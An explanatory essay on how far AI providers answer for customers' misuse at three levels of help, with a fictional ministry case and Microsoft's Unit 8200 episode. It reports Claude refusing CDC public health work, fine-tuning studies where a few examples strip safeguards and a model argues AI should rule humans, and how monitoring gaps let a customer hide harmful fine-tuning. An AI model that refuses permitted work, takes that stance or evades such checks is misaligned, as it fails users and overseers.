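# When an AI Provider Becomes Responsible for What Its Customers Do: API Access, Fine-Tuning and Embedded Engineers

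## Three levels of AI help, and what responsibility means

An AI provider is a company that develops or hosts an AI model and sells access to it or help in using it. Its customers are other organisations, such as banks, hospitals and police forces. Sometimes a customer uses the model in a way that injures third parties who never dealt with the provider. This injury is called downstream harm, and the question of provider responsibility is whether the provider must answer for any of it.

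The customer is usually the obvious culprit. The provider's responsibility is harder to judge, partly because selling AI covers very different kinds of work. A provider may offer the same model to a million businesses on the same terms, or it may send engineers to work in one customer's office for a year and build the system that does the damage. Most people would probably hold the provider more responsible in the second case. Whether courts and regulators agree depends on which body of law they apply, and often on facts that are only loosely related to how much the provider helped.

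### API access

The lightest form of help is API access, which lets customers use a standard model over the internet, all on the same terms. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands through which the customer's software sends text to the provider's computers and gets the model's answer back. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, to use Claude, the company's family of models, a customer needs an account and either a key (a secret code that identifies the account) or an equivalent automated sign-in. The customer writes the instructions, chooses the data and builds any surrounding software, and nobody at Anthropic has to discuss the project.

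Even at the standard level, a customer can get a great deal of capability with very little human help. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page advertises Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest models on public sale, along with hosted environments where customers can run agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks).

### Fine-tuning

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training. Fine-tuning continues that training on a customer's own data, which changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, each training example pairs a request with the answer the customer wants.

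Fine-tuning can be almost as impersonal as API access. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which no Google employee takes part. The customer picks a version of Google's Gemini model, uploads a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500), leaves a few technical settings at their defaults and presses a button.

Supported fine-tuning adds the provider's expertise, in varying amounts. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supplies training recipes written by its own scientists, while the customer's data and the finished model stay in the customer's account. It also offers reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program grades the model's attempts and training pushes the model towards higher scores. The customer can write that program and connect it from its own systems, in which case Amazon supplies the tools for training the model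 towards a goal the customer sets. Customers can also ask for expert help from AWS's Generative AI Innovation Center.

The French company Mistral AI goes further. Its *Forge* service covers data preparation, training, evaluation and operation of the finished model, which can run on Mistral's computers, in a private cloud or on the customer's premises. Security agencies already buy this kind of help. Mistral lists as a customer HTX, the science and technology agency for Singapore's police and other home-affairs services. To give officers more accurate answers, HTX fine-tunes models with Mistral's help and is building a series of its own. The work involves no allegation of harm, and answering officers' questions is very different from deciding whom they should arrest.

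OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Embedded engineers

Four days after that first cut-off, OpenAI launched a business at the other end of the range. An embedded engineer is a provider's employee who works inside the customer's team on the customer's system. Companies usually call this a "forward-deployed engineer". *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes someone who alternates between customers' teams and the provider's product teams. The role took shape at Palantir, a data-analysis company that began by writing software for American intelligence agencies.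 Until 2016, Palantir had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers (Orosz, 2025). *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) describes large technology companies copying the model.

The new OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI majority-owns and controls, started with more than $4 billion of investment. In a typical engagement, according to OpenAI (2026), engineers first diagnose where AI would be most valuable, then select a few workflows with help from the customer's leadership and operating teams. They then work inside the organisation to design, build, test and deploy the systems, and connect the models to the customer's data, tools and business processes. Buying the consulting firm Tomoro was to add about 150 such specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported in July that a second purchase would take the number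 into the hundreds.

Zhao's (赵) *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes what an embedded OpenAI engineer changed at the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. The engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. OpenAI typically places one to five engineers in a team, for months or years.

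Anthropic has done something similar, with a more complicated corporate structure. In May 2026, *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a joint venture with investment firms to build custom systems for mid-sized companies and support them over the long term. The venture opened in July as Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of the investors, describes it as a standalone company built around the staff of an acquired firm, Fractional AI, and engineers from Anthropic. An Ode customer may therefore have people from two employers working on the same system.

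Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes staff who embed with users to understand their problems at first hand, but the company's AI platform connects customers to language models that other companies make. The engineers who know what the system is for may therefore work for a different company from the one that trained the model. Palantir can know its customers more closely than OpenAI can, because it had 954 of them at the end of 2025, while OpenAI says more than a million businesses have adopted its products. Palantir's twenty largest customers paid an average of $93.9 million each, and 54% of its $4.5 billion revenue came from government.

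The three levels also overlap. Mistral's customers who are training a model, possibly on their own hardware, can pay extra for what VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes as embedded AI researchers, so a single contract can cover both fine-tuning and embedded engineering.

### Four things that change, not always together

Behind the labels are four variables that could matter to anyone assigning responsibility:

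- **Fit:** how closely the provider's work serves one particular purpose. A general model that answers questions about anything has a loose fit; a tool that grades loan applications for one bank has a tight one.
- **Knowledge:** what the provider's staff have learned about the customer and the use.
- **Control:** whether the provider can still change the system, restrict it or switch it off.
- **Duration:** how long the provider stays involved.

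The four often don't rise together as help gets more intensive. An API customer gets the loosest fit, but the model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can close the account. A model that the provider has helped to tune for one narrow task fits more closely, but it may run on the customer's own servers, where the provider no longer controls it. Self-serve fine-tuning also tightens the fit, without any of the provider's employees learning what the model is for.

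Duration is just as loosely tied to the rest. An engineer may leave after a few months, while an ordinary API connection runs for years. A supplier can also keep working on a system after its engineers leave. Palantir's Apollo product, for example, continuously delivers updates to systems in almost any environment.

Knowing how a customer uses an AI system can make a provider more responsible for harm, but it also helps the provider prevent it. Palantir's job advertisement for forward-deployed engineers describes the role as "a radical commitment to the outcome", which is attractive to a customer but uncomfortable if the outcome is abuse. Someone who understands the use can also add safeguards or refuse the job, and a provider that avoids learning about the use gives up that chance. Palantir states that it declines work for which it can find no ethically responsible solution.

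### A running example: the interior ministry

In a fictional case, the interior ministry of a foreign country wants to rank some 40,000 residents for questioning, with the most suspicious first. Its case files on them contain informants' reports, travel records and phone contacts. Human rights groups have already published reports that the ministry's officers detain government critics without charge when the ministry buys help from an American AI provider. The provider is selling its help for the fee and does not want anyone detained.

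In version A, the ministry uses the API. It opens an account in its own name and accepts the standard terms. Its programmers send each file to the model and ask for a score from 0 to 100, and their own software sorts the results.

In version B, the ministry fine-tunes a model on its case files with the provider's support. The provider's specialists help prepare the training examples, each pairing an old file with the ministry's verdict on whether the person in it deserved questioning. They see sample files and know the purpose. After ten weeks they hand over the model, which the ministry runs on its own servers.

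In version C, the provider's engineers build the ranking system on site. They connect the databases, write the scoring method and design the screen that officers use. In the fourth month they learn that officers are detaining people straight from the list. They carry on, and they are still maintaining the system a year later.

| | A: API access | B: Supported fine-tuning | C: Embedded engineers |
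|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | General model; the ministry writes the instruction | Model trained to reproduce the ministry's past judgments | Whole system built for this one task |
| Knowledge | Name on the account; no employee has discussed the project | Purpose and sample files | Purpose, data, scoring method and the detentions |
| Control after launch | Provider runs the model and can close the account | None | Engineers can alter or stop the system |
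| Duration | As long as the account stays open | Ten weeks | Over a year, and continuing |

The outcome is the same in all three versions. Officers detain several hundred people from the top of the list and wrongly hold many of them for weeks. Some of these people are held by mistake, because the model gave weight to a shared surname or a misdialled call. Others are held because the ministry regards attendance at a demonstration as a sign of danger. In version A the ministry puts that rule into its instruction. In version B the model learns it from the old verdicts, and in version C an engineer writes it into the scoring method because the ministry asked for it. The mistakes and the policy are different wrongs, and a law may cover only one of them.

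### What it can mean to be responsible

Suppose one of the detainees, released after three weeks, asks whether the provider is responsible. The question could mean at least five things, and the answers may differ.

To establish criminal responsibility, the state would have to prove that the company or individual employees committed an offence, ordinarily to a higher standard than in a civil case. A conviction could lead to a fine or prison. Some countries do not prosecute companies at all.

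Civil responsibility is the kind the detainee could pursue personally, usually for money, and it takes two easily confused forms. The provider may be liable for its own fault, for instance because it supplied a defective model or because its engineer wrote a careless scoring method. Or it may be liable for the ministry's wrong because it helped. Lawyers call this second form secondary liability, and its main variety is aiding and abetting, which means assisting another's wrong with the state of mind the law requires. A claim about a defective model need not show that the provider knew what the ministry was planning, but in an aiding and abetting claim the parties often dispute the provider's state of mind.

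A company can have regulatory responsibility even if no one is harmed. A statute may require it to assess risks, keep records or obtain a licence, and an authority can penalise it for failing to do so. The European Union's AI Act works largely this way (it uses "provider" more narrowly, roughly for whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name). Export controls also work this way, and can require a licence to send technology, or in some cases know-how, to a foreign buyer.

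Contractual responsibility is what the provider and the ministry owe each other under their contract. The acceptable-use policy, which sets out what a customer may not do with the service, may give the provider the right to cut the ministry off, and other clauses may settle which of them pays if a third party sues. The detainee did not sign the contract and in most cases cannot enforce it. For the same reason, a clause that makes the ministry bear all the risk does not by itself defeat the detainee's claim against the provider.

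The last responsibility is to respect human rights, as set out in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses. They should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products or services through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to them. This responsibility is the widest of the five but the weakest in court, because the principles do not bind companies by themselves and the detainee could not sue on them alone. The principles apply to both version A and version C, though what the provider should do may be quite different in each.

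## What the provider knows and controls at each level

An API customer's requests normally pass through the provider's computers, so the provider receives a lot of information about its customers, but its employees may not know what those customers are doing. In version A of the running example, the ministry's instruction to treat attendance at a demonstration as a sign of danger reaches the provider some 40,000 times, once with each case file. Whether an employee ever reads it depends on what the provider's software flags, how long the provider keeps the text and what contract the ministry has.

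### API access

A classifier, a program that estimates whether text belongs to a forbidden category, usually checks the text first, and it works fast enough to affect the answer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the milder steps OpenAI can take. It can hold back a response while it runs further checks, and cancel the response if it fails them. It can also block a single end user, whom the customer's software identifies with a code, without blocking the customer's other users. For now, these individual blocks target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. After repeated violations, OpenAI may cut off the customer's whole organisation.

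Human review happens later, if at all. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's standard period is also 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but it may keep a flagged exchange for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

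So the provider in version A will probably learn about the ranking only if something triggers a flag. When OpenAI and Anthropic explain their monitoring, they mostly mention cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud and stolen passwords. A request to score a police file from 0 to 100 closely resembles the risk assessments that insurers and public agencies do every day. The rule about demonstrations is a strong clue, and a classifier built to detect political repression might catch it. But a provider that filters mainly for weapons could process all 40,000 files without an alert.

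A provider can also investigate a customer as a whole, but someone first has to give it a reason to, as press reports did before Microsoft investigated its Israeli military customer.

Some customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. OpenAI has to approve such customers, and they are responsible for making sure that their own users follow its policies. Even under these contracts, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them.

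Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero retention for its strongest models in June 2026, beginning with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so software that checks each request without storing it will miss the pattern. The rule now also covers Fable 5.2, though eligible customers can get a temporary exemption.

Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses had difficulty with the rule, and both companies have since designed systems in which their software examines text that their employees cannot read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests and reports only the category and severity of an alert to OpenAI. OpenAI can act on the alert, but its staff never see the text unless the customer shares it.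 Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which the text can stay in the customer's cloud account. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and Anthropic's employees need not review anything.

That works well if the wrongdoer is a hacker with a stolen password or an employee of the bank, but badly if it is the customer. If the ministry had such a contract, an alert about the ranking would go to the people who ordered it. Anthropic might never approve a foreign interior ministry for the scheme, and that decision would then matter more than any later monitoring.

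### Resale and isolated networks

Many customers use a model through a cloud company rather than buying from the developer. The cloud company may then be the only one of the two that can see the text.

| Route | Who keeps the text | Which company's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic's, in limited cases such as a flag |
| Claude Fable 5.2, through Amazon | Amazon, for up to 30 days | Amazon's |
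| OpenAI models, through Microsoft | Microsoft, for samples that its monitoring selects | Microsoft's |
| Claude on the Pentagon's systems | Anthropic keeps nothing and sees nothing | None of Anthropic's |

Amazon's arrangement has changed since Fable 5 launched. At launch, customers had to let Amazon pass their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon now does the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access, and Anthropic receives none of the text, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Google Cloud and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of their arrangement. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. One of the two documents may be out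 of date, but a customer who read only one could be wrong about who can see their data.

Microsoft states more categorically that prompts, outputs and training data are not available to OpenAI. If a customer misuses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's service, Microsoft's reviewers may find out without OpenAI's reviewers knowing.

Customers with more bargaining power may be harder to observe. Google normally logs prompts for its ordinary Gemini models only when a classifier flags something, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers that sign a separate master agreement for Google's cloud, as a ministry is likely to, are exempt from this logging by default. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review, but automated checks may continue, and Microsoft can limit a customer's access if these checks detect severe or repeated abuse.

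In an isolated government network, the developer may be unable to see how its model is used at all. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put the details on record. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, arguing among other things that Anthropic might disable the model during a military operation.

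The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in August that the declaration was unlawful. On the undisputed facts, Anthropic could not have done what the department feared. Once it has supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software on the system gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the two bans "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic would have no technical means of noticing if the department broke them.

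Anthropic would keep some influence over the future, because a deployed Claude model never changes. Any improvement requires a new model, which Anthropic can decline to supply, but the old one keeps working.

A provider can keep more control than this over a classified deployment. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates itself. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could, but it is less clear how much it can verify, since a classifier may detect a request to analyse someone's movements but not whether the person is American or how the government got the data.

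### Fine-tuning

A model's training is the only safeguard that needs no connection to the provider. If the developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, the model will tend to refuse them on an isolated network too, although fine-tuning can weaken this protection.

Fine-tuning also gives the provider much better information. A single prompt may be hard to interpret, but a training file contains many examples of what the customer wants the model to do. Anyone who read fifty rows of the ministry's file would understand that the model is supposed to pick people for questioning, and a few hundred rows might reveal that demonstrators tend to get the worse verdicts. The provider may also keep the file for a long time. OpenAI keeps training files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and its zero-retention option does not cover fine-tuning.

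Most of the review during fine-tuning is also automated. When a customer uploads training data, Microsoft's software checks it and fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set level. The sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence as the problems. After training, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it, and the service records only whether the model is deployable.

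OpenAI's checks appear similar. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's rejection message, which said the file contained too many examples that broke its policies or was an attempt to make a model that would break them. The user had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool and none had failed, so the company probably judges the file as a whole or applies a stricter standard. A job log in another post, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, lists a further test of the finished model against OpenAI's usage policies.

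These checks catch some dangers better than others. A filter for violent content could pass the ministry's file, which contains no hate speech or instructions for building anything. The file consists of office prose followed by verdicts, and the harm comes from what officers do with those verdicts. The specialists in version B know what the file is for without using a filter.

The checks can also miss changes in the model's general behaviour. In an early experiment described in a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, researchers fine-tuned two models on openly harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both, at a cost of 20 cents on OpenAI's service. The models became more willing to help with a broad range of harmful requests that the examples had not covered, and the researchers concluded that the training had removed a general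 restraint and taught the models nothing new. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no bad intent also weakened the safeguards, though less.

Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow training can have broad side effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time (for example, arguing that AI should rule over humans), while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers rewrote the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. Because the code was the same, the difference apparently came from the intention the examples implied.

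Neither experiment predicts what the ministry's file would do to a current model, but they give the specialists in version B a reason to test more than accuracy. A model that has learned to copy past verdicts could also have changed in ways nobody asked for, and the provider has the original model for comparison and staff who know how to test it. Even so, *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a determined customer may be able to hide a harmful change by using training data that looks innocent and producing a model that behaves well when the provider tests it.

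What happens next depends on where the model runs. OpenAI and Microsoft host the models that customers tune on their services, and OpenAI's safety checks cover them as they cover its standard ones. In version B the ministry takes the model away. The provider knows precisely what the model is for, and from the day of the handover it cannot see a single score. (The modification may also change which company regulators treat as the model's provider.)

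### Embedded engineers

There is little public evidence about what embedded engineers see from day to day, and much of it comes from companies advertising the service. But we can infer a good deal from the job itself. Engineers who connect a model to a customer's databases have to look at the data in them. They also write the prompts and the tests used to judge whether the system works.

Engineers may learn the most about the ministry's policy when they write the tests. To check a ranking of 40,000 residents, an engineer needs some cases with a known right answer, so they have to ask the ministry who belongs at the top and why. If the ministry says "people who go to demonstrations", the engineer has learned the policy and, by putting it into a test, has helped make it part of the system. At that point the engineer can also object, or propose a design that leaves the rule out.

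Engineers also learn things that never enter the system. In version C, the provider would not have learned of the detentions from a classifier, because they happen in a police station and don't appear in any prompt.

But only a few employees have this knowledge, and the company may have trouble getting it from them. An ordinary confidentiality clause mainly stops the engineers from telling outsiders. Some customers also forbid them to share details with colleagues who are not on the project. The rules on classified information are stricter still. In the United States, a person with access to it may share it only with people who have the right clearance and need to know, so an engineer who saw a forbidden use in classified work could not simply email the company's policy team.

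OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department partly addresses this problem. It provides for cleared forward-deployed engineers, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", so the engineers would at least have specialists they could talk to. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it does not explain who would decide to do so, or how much an executive without the right clearance could learn beforehand. A provider could give a cleared reviewer the authority to stop work, or let the engineers report only a category and a severity, much as OpenAI's monitoring software does for its zero-retention customers.

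A provider can also be penalized for asking how its model is used. According to the department, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a remark to a software vendor that supports such operations. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and its chief executive told the department that the company had no objection. In its memorandum, the department nevertheless counted the question among its reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat. The court rejected this, writing that a vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". The ruling came six months after the department had moved to exclude Anthropic, and other suppliers may have concluded that it is safer not to ask.

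### Knowledge and control don't rise together

The provider's knowledge tends to increase from API access to embedded engineers, at least among the people doing the work, but its control depends mostly on who runs the system. Suppose the engineers in version C had left in the sixth month and the ministry had kept the system on its own servers. They would know more about the detentions than anyone else at the company, but they could only protest and refuse further help. The provider in version A knows far less but could cut the ministry off within minutes.

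A provider that can control a model but knows little about how a customer uses it will intervene clumsily. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The safeguards had been written for the general public and unintentionally obstructed the agency's public health work. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem after learning of it. The better a provider understands a customer, the more precisely it can intervene, for instance by removing the rule about demonstrations and leaving the rest of the ministry's software alone.

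The provider can also act too late. The ministry in version A could probably score all 40,000 files in a day. If the provider notices three weeks later, it may still have the requests in its logs and can still close the account, but the ministry already has the finished list on its own computers and its officers no longer need the model.

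## How cloud and AI providers enforce acceptable-use policies

A provider can act against a customer who misuses its service without going to court, because the acceptable-use policy is part of the contract, and this can be much faster than a lawsuit. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the Israeli military's access to its services 50 days after a newspaper published allegations of mass surveillance. But the provider also decides whether to investigate and what counts as a breach, and outsiders may never hear about either decision.

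### What the policies prohibit

A government can often make its own surveillance legal, so for a customer like the interior ministry in the running example, the difference between a policy that bans a use outright and one that bans it only when it is illegal matters a great deal. The table compares the usage policies that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in autumn 2025 with the rules of two cloud companies.

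| | Rules closest to the ministry's ranking | Rules that matter most to governments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No profiling of people by their social behaviour; no predicting crime from profiling alone | National security and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic | No predictive policing; no scoring of people's trustworthiness without notice or consent | Anthropic can agree different terms with particular agencies |
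| Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians; no unlawful harm | Customers must keep humans in oversight of AI |
| Amazon | No illegal activity or violation of others' rights; no unlawful tracking with AI | AI may not perform a weapon's lethal function without human control |

The ministry would plainly break OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. Its lawyers could defend the tracking under Amazon's rules by citing a national law that permits it, although the clause on other people's rights is broad enough for Amazon to act if it wanted to. The lawyers could tell Microsoft that ranking 40,000 people who already have police files is not mass surveillance.

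Microsoft's account of its rules has become more specific. In May, Microsoft (2025) said its terms banned uses that inflict harm, or that affect people in ways the law prohibits. By August, it said its standard terms prohibit storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says the company has insisted on that principle for more than two decades, but the May statement did not mention it.

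The same rules generally cover fine-tuned models. OpenAI rejects training files that look like an attempt to build a rule-breaking model, so a customer can be in breach before it has used the model on anyone. In version B, ending the contract after the handover may take away the ministry's right to use the model, but the ministry still has the model.

Governments sometimes negotiate looser rules than businesses get. The policy that covered the US Defense Department's use of Claude in January 2026 had fewer restrictions than Anthropic's commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. So a provider's public policy is a poor guide to what a particular ministry has agreed to.

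### From trigger to appeal

A breach has no consequences until the provider learns of it, which may happen through an automated flag, a complaint from an employee or a victim, or a press report. Automated flags could easily miss a project like the ministry's, so the provider is more likely to hear about it from a person.

The provider then investigates. It can read its billing records, its staff's emails and any logs it kept, and it can ask the customer for an explanation. But it may have promised not to read the customer's stored data, which is often the only direct evidence of what the customer is doing.

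A provider that finds a breach can warn the customer, block one user, disable one service, suspend the account or end the contract. Under Google Cloud's standard agreement, Google can ask a customer to correct a policy breach and suspend the service if the customer doesn't do so within 24 hours. Amazon's agreement gives a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before Amazon ends the contract, though Amazon can suspend service sooner in some cases, such as a security risk. A provider with embedded engineers can also withdraw them. In version C, losing the engineers might hurt the ministry more than losing the model, since it could buy another model fairly easily.

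Customers normally appeal an enforcement decision to the company that made it. OpenAI and Anthropic let suspended users ask for a review, and a large customer can expect a meeting. A customer that still disagrees can sue for breach of contract. The people the customer harmed have no part in these appeals or lawsuits, and they cannot appeal if the provider decides to do nothing.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

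In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile intelligence from mass surveillance. Internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, which recounts the AP's findings. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency.

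Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help. Reviewers interviewed dozens of employees. In May Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It added it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied.

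The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call. The Guardian's report, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), said that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' mobile phone calls each day on Azure. +972 Magazine's companion report, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked internal Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

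Three intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer described searching them for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Several sources also said the system had prevented attacks on Israelis.

If the reporting is right, Microsoft worked much more closely with Unit 8200 than a provider of ordinary cloud storage would. +972 Magazine describes a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers who worked with the unit to build a customized and segregated area within Azure. One internal document described daily contact between the engineers and the unit, and some of the engineers had served in it. In January 2025 the same three outlets had reported that the defence ministry agreed to buy about 19,000 hours of engineering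 support and consulting from Microsoft between October 2023 and June 2024, for roughly $10 million. Those hours were for the whole ministry, so Unit 8200's share cannot be determined from the total.

Microsoft has confirmed only part of this:

| What journalists reported | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|
| The military stored data on Azure in the Netherlands | Confirms use of storage there and of AI services, without saying how much |
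| Microsoft built a customized, segregated area for Unit 8200 | Has not confirmed it; says the unit was interested in security protections that many customers get, and tested them |
| Engineers gave the unit and the ministry extensive support | Confirms selling professional services to the ministry, but not the hours or the daily contact |
| Chief executive Satya Nadella backed the project at a meeting in 2021 | Says he attended for ten minutes, and that claims of leadership support are false |
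| The unit used the recordings to plan airstrikes | Has not confirmed it |

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The review would not involve opening the ministry's files. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

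On 25 September Smith announced that these records supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit, but *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken Microsoft's terms by storing the surveillance data.

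Billing records can show how much storage a customer uses, but not what is in it, so Microsoft acted on an inference. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Israeli representatives could rebut it by supplying information showing that their use was permitted. Microsoft has not published their answer, but it did not restore the services.

Most of the relationship continued. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation, and it still helps protect Israel from cyberattacks. When the AP asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, the company declined to answer, according to SecurityWeek. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities, but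 Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* judged that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move data to Amazon, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025), so the loss may have been brief.

Human rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. In Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), several called on the company to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF and four others asked it to publish the investigation's findings.

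Microsoft closed the matter on 4 June 2026 with a five-page summary. The factual findings had not changed. The company promised better reviews before signing national security contracts, and periodic checks afterwards for changes in the project or the political situation. It also promised employees clearer guidance on when to raise concerns, and had already opened an anonymous channel for raising them.

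The head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers had left by then. Local media linked the head's departure to violations of the company's code of ethics (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*), but Microsoft's summary mentions no departures. Microsoft then put the Israeli subsidiary under the management of Microsoft France (IHRB, *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*), and in August appointed a new head from outside the company.

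### Why the engineers did not raise the alarm

Working more closely with the customer does not appear to have helped Microsoft detect the problem earlier in this case. If the leaked documents are accurate, its engineers were working closely with the unit by early 2022, more than three years before the company acted.

Some of the people closest to the project probably had a good idea of its purpose. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what it was for. But the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had said it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft says it did not know about the surveillance.

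Both accounts could be true if the subsidiary knew and headquarters did not. Davies and Abraham report that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with them, and that the inquiry looked at employees' conflicting loyalties after the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. Those ties made the collaboration easier and may have made it harder for employees to report the customer. Security clearances could have added to the problem. Microsoft's promised changes include closer oversight of clearances that foreign governments issue to its staff.

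This is one case, and Microsoft disputes important parts of it, but it suggests that embedding engineers does little to protect a provider unless those engineers are willing and allowed to tell someone who can stop the work. In version C, the engineers know about the detentions for at least eight months. Whether the provider acts may depend on whether any of them reports to a manager outside the project.

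### Why enforcement followed publicity

Smith attributes Microsoft's late discovery to privacy, saying that the Guardian had sources outside the company with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is surely part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Like the first review, the second did not open the customer's files, yet it found enough evidence in Microsoft's own records to act. Many of those records presumably existed in May, when the first review found nothing.

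The blind spots that Microsoft listed in May don't explain the difference either, because the data was stored on Azure, not on the military's own servers or another company's cloud.

A more convincing explanation is that the August article gave the investigators something specific to check. Microsoft said the article raised "additional and precise allegations". It is hard to establish from business records whether Azure has harmed anyone in Gaza, but much easier to establish whether the ministry is using a lot of storage in the Netherlands. Publicity alone was not enough, since the AP had already reported mass surveillance in February.

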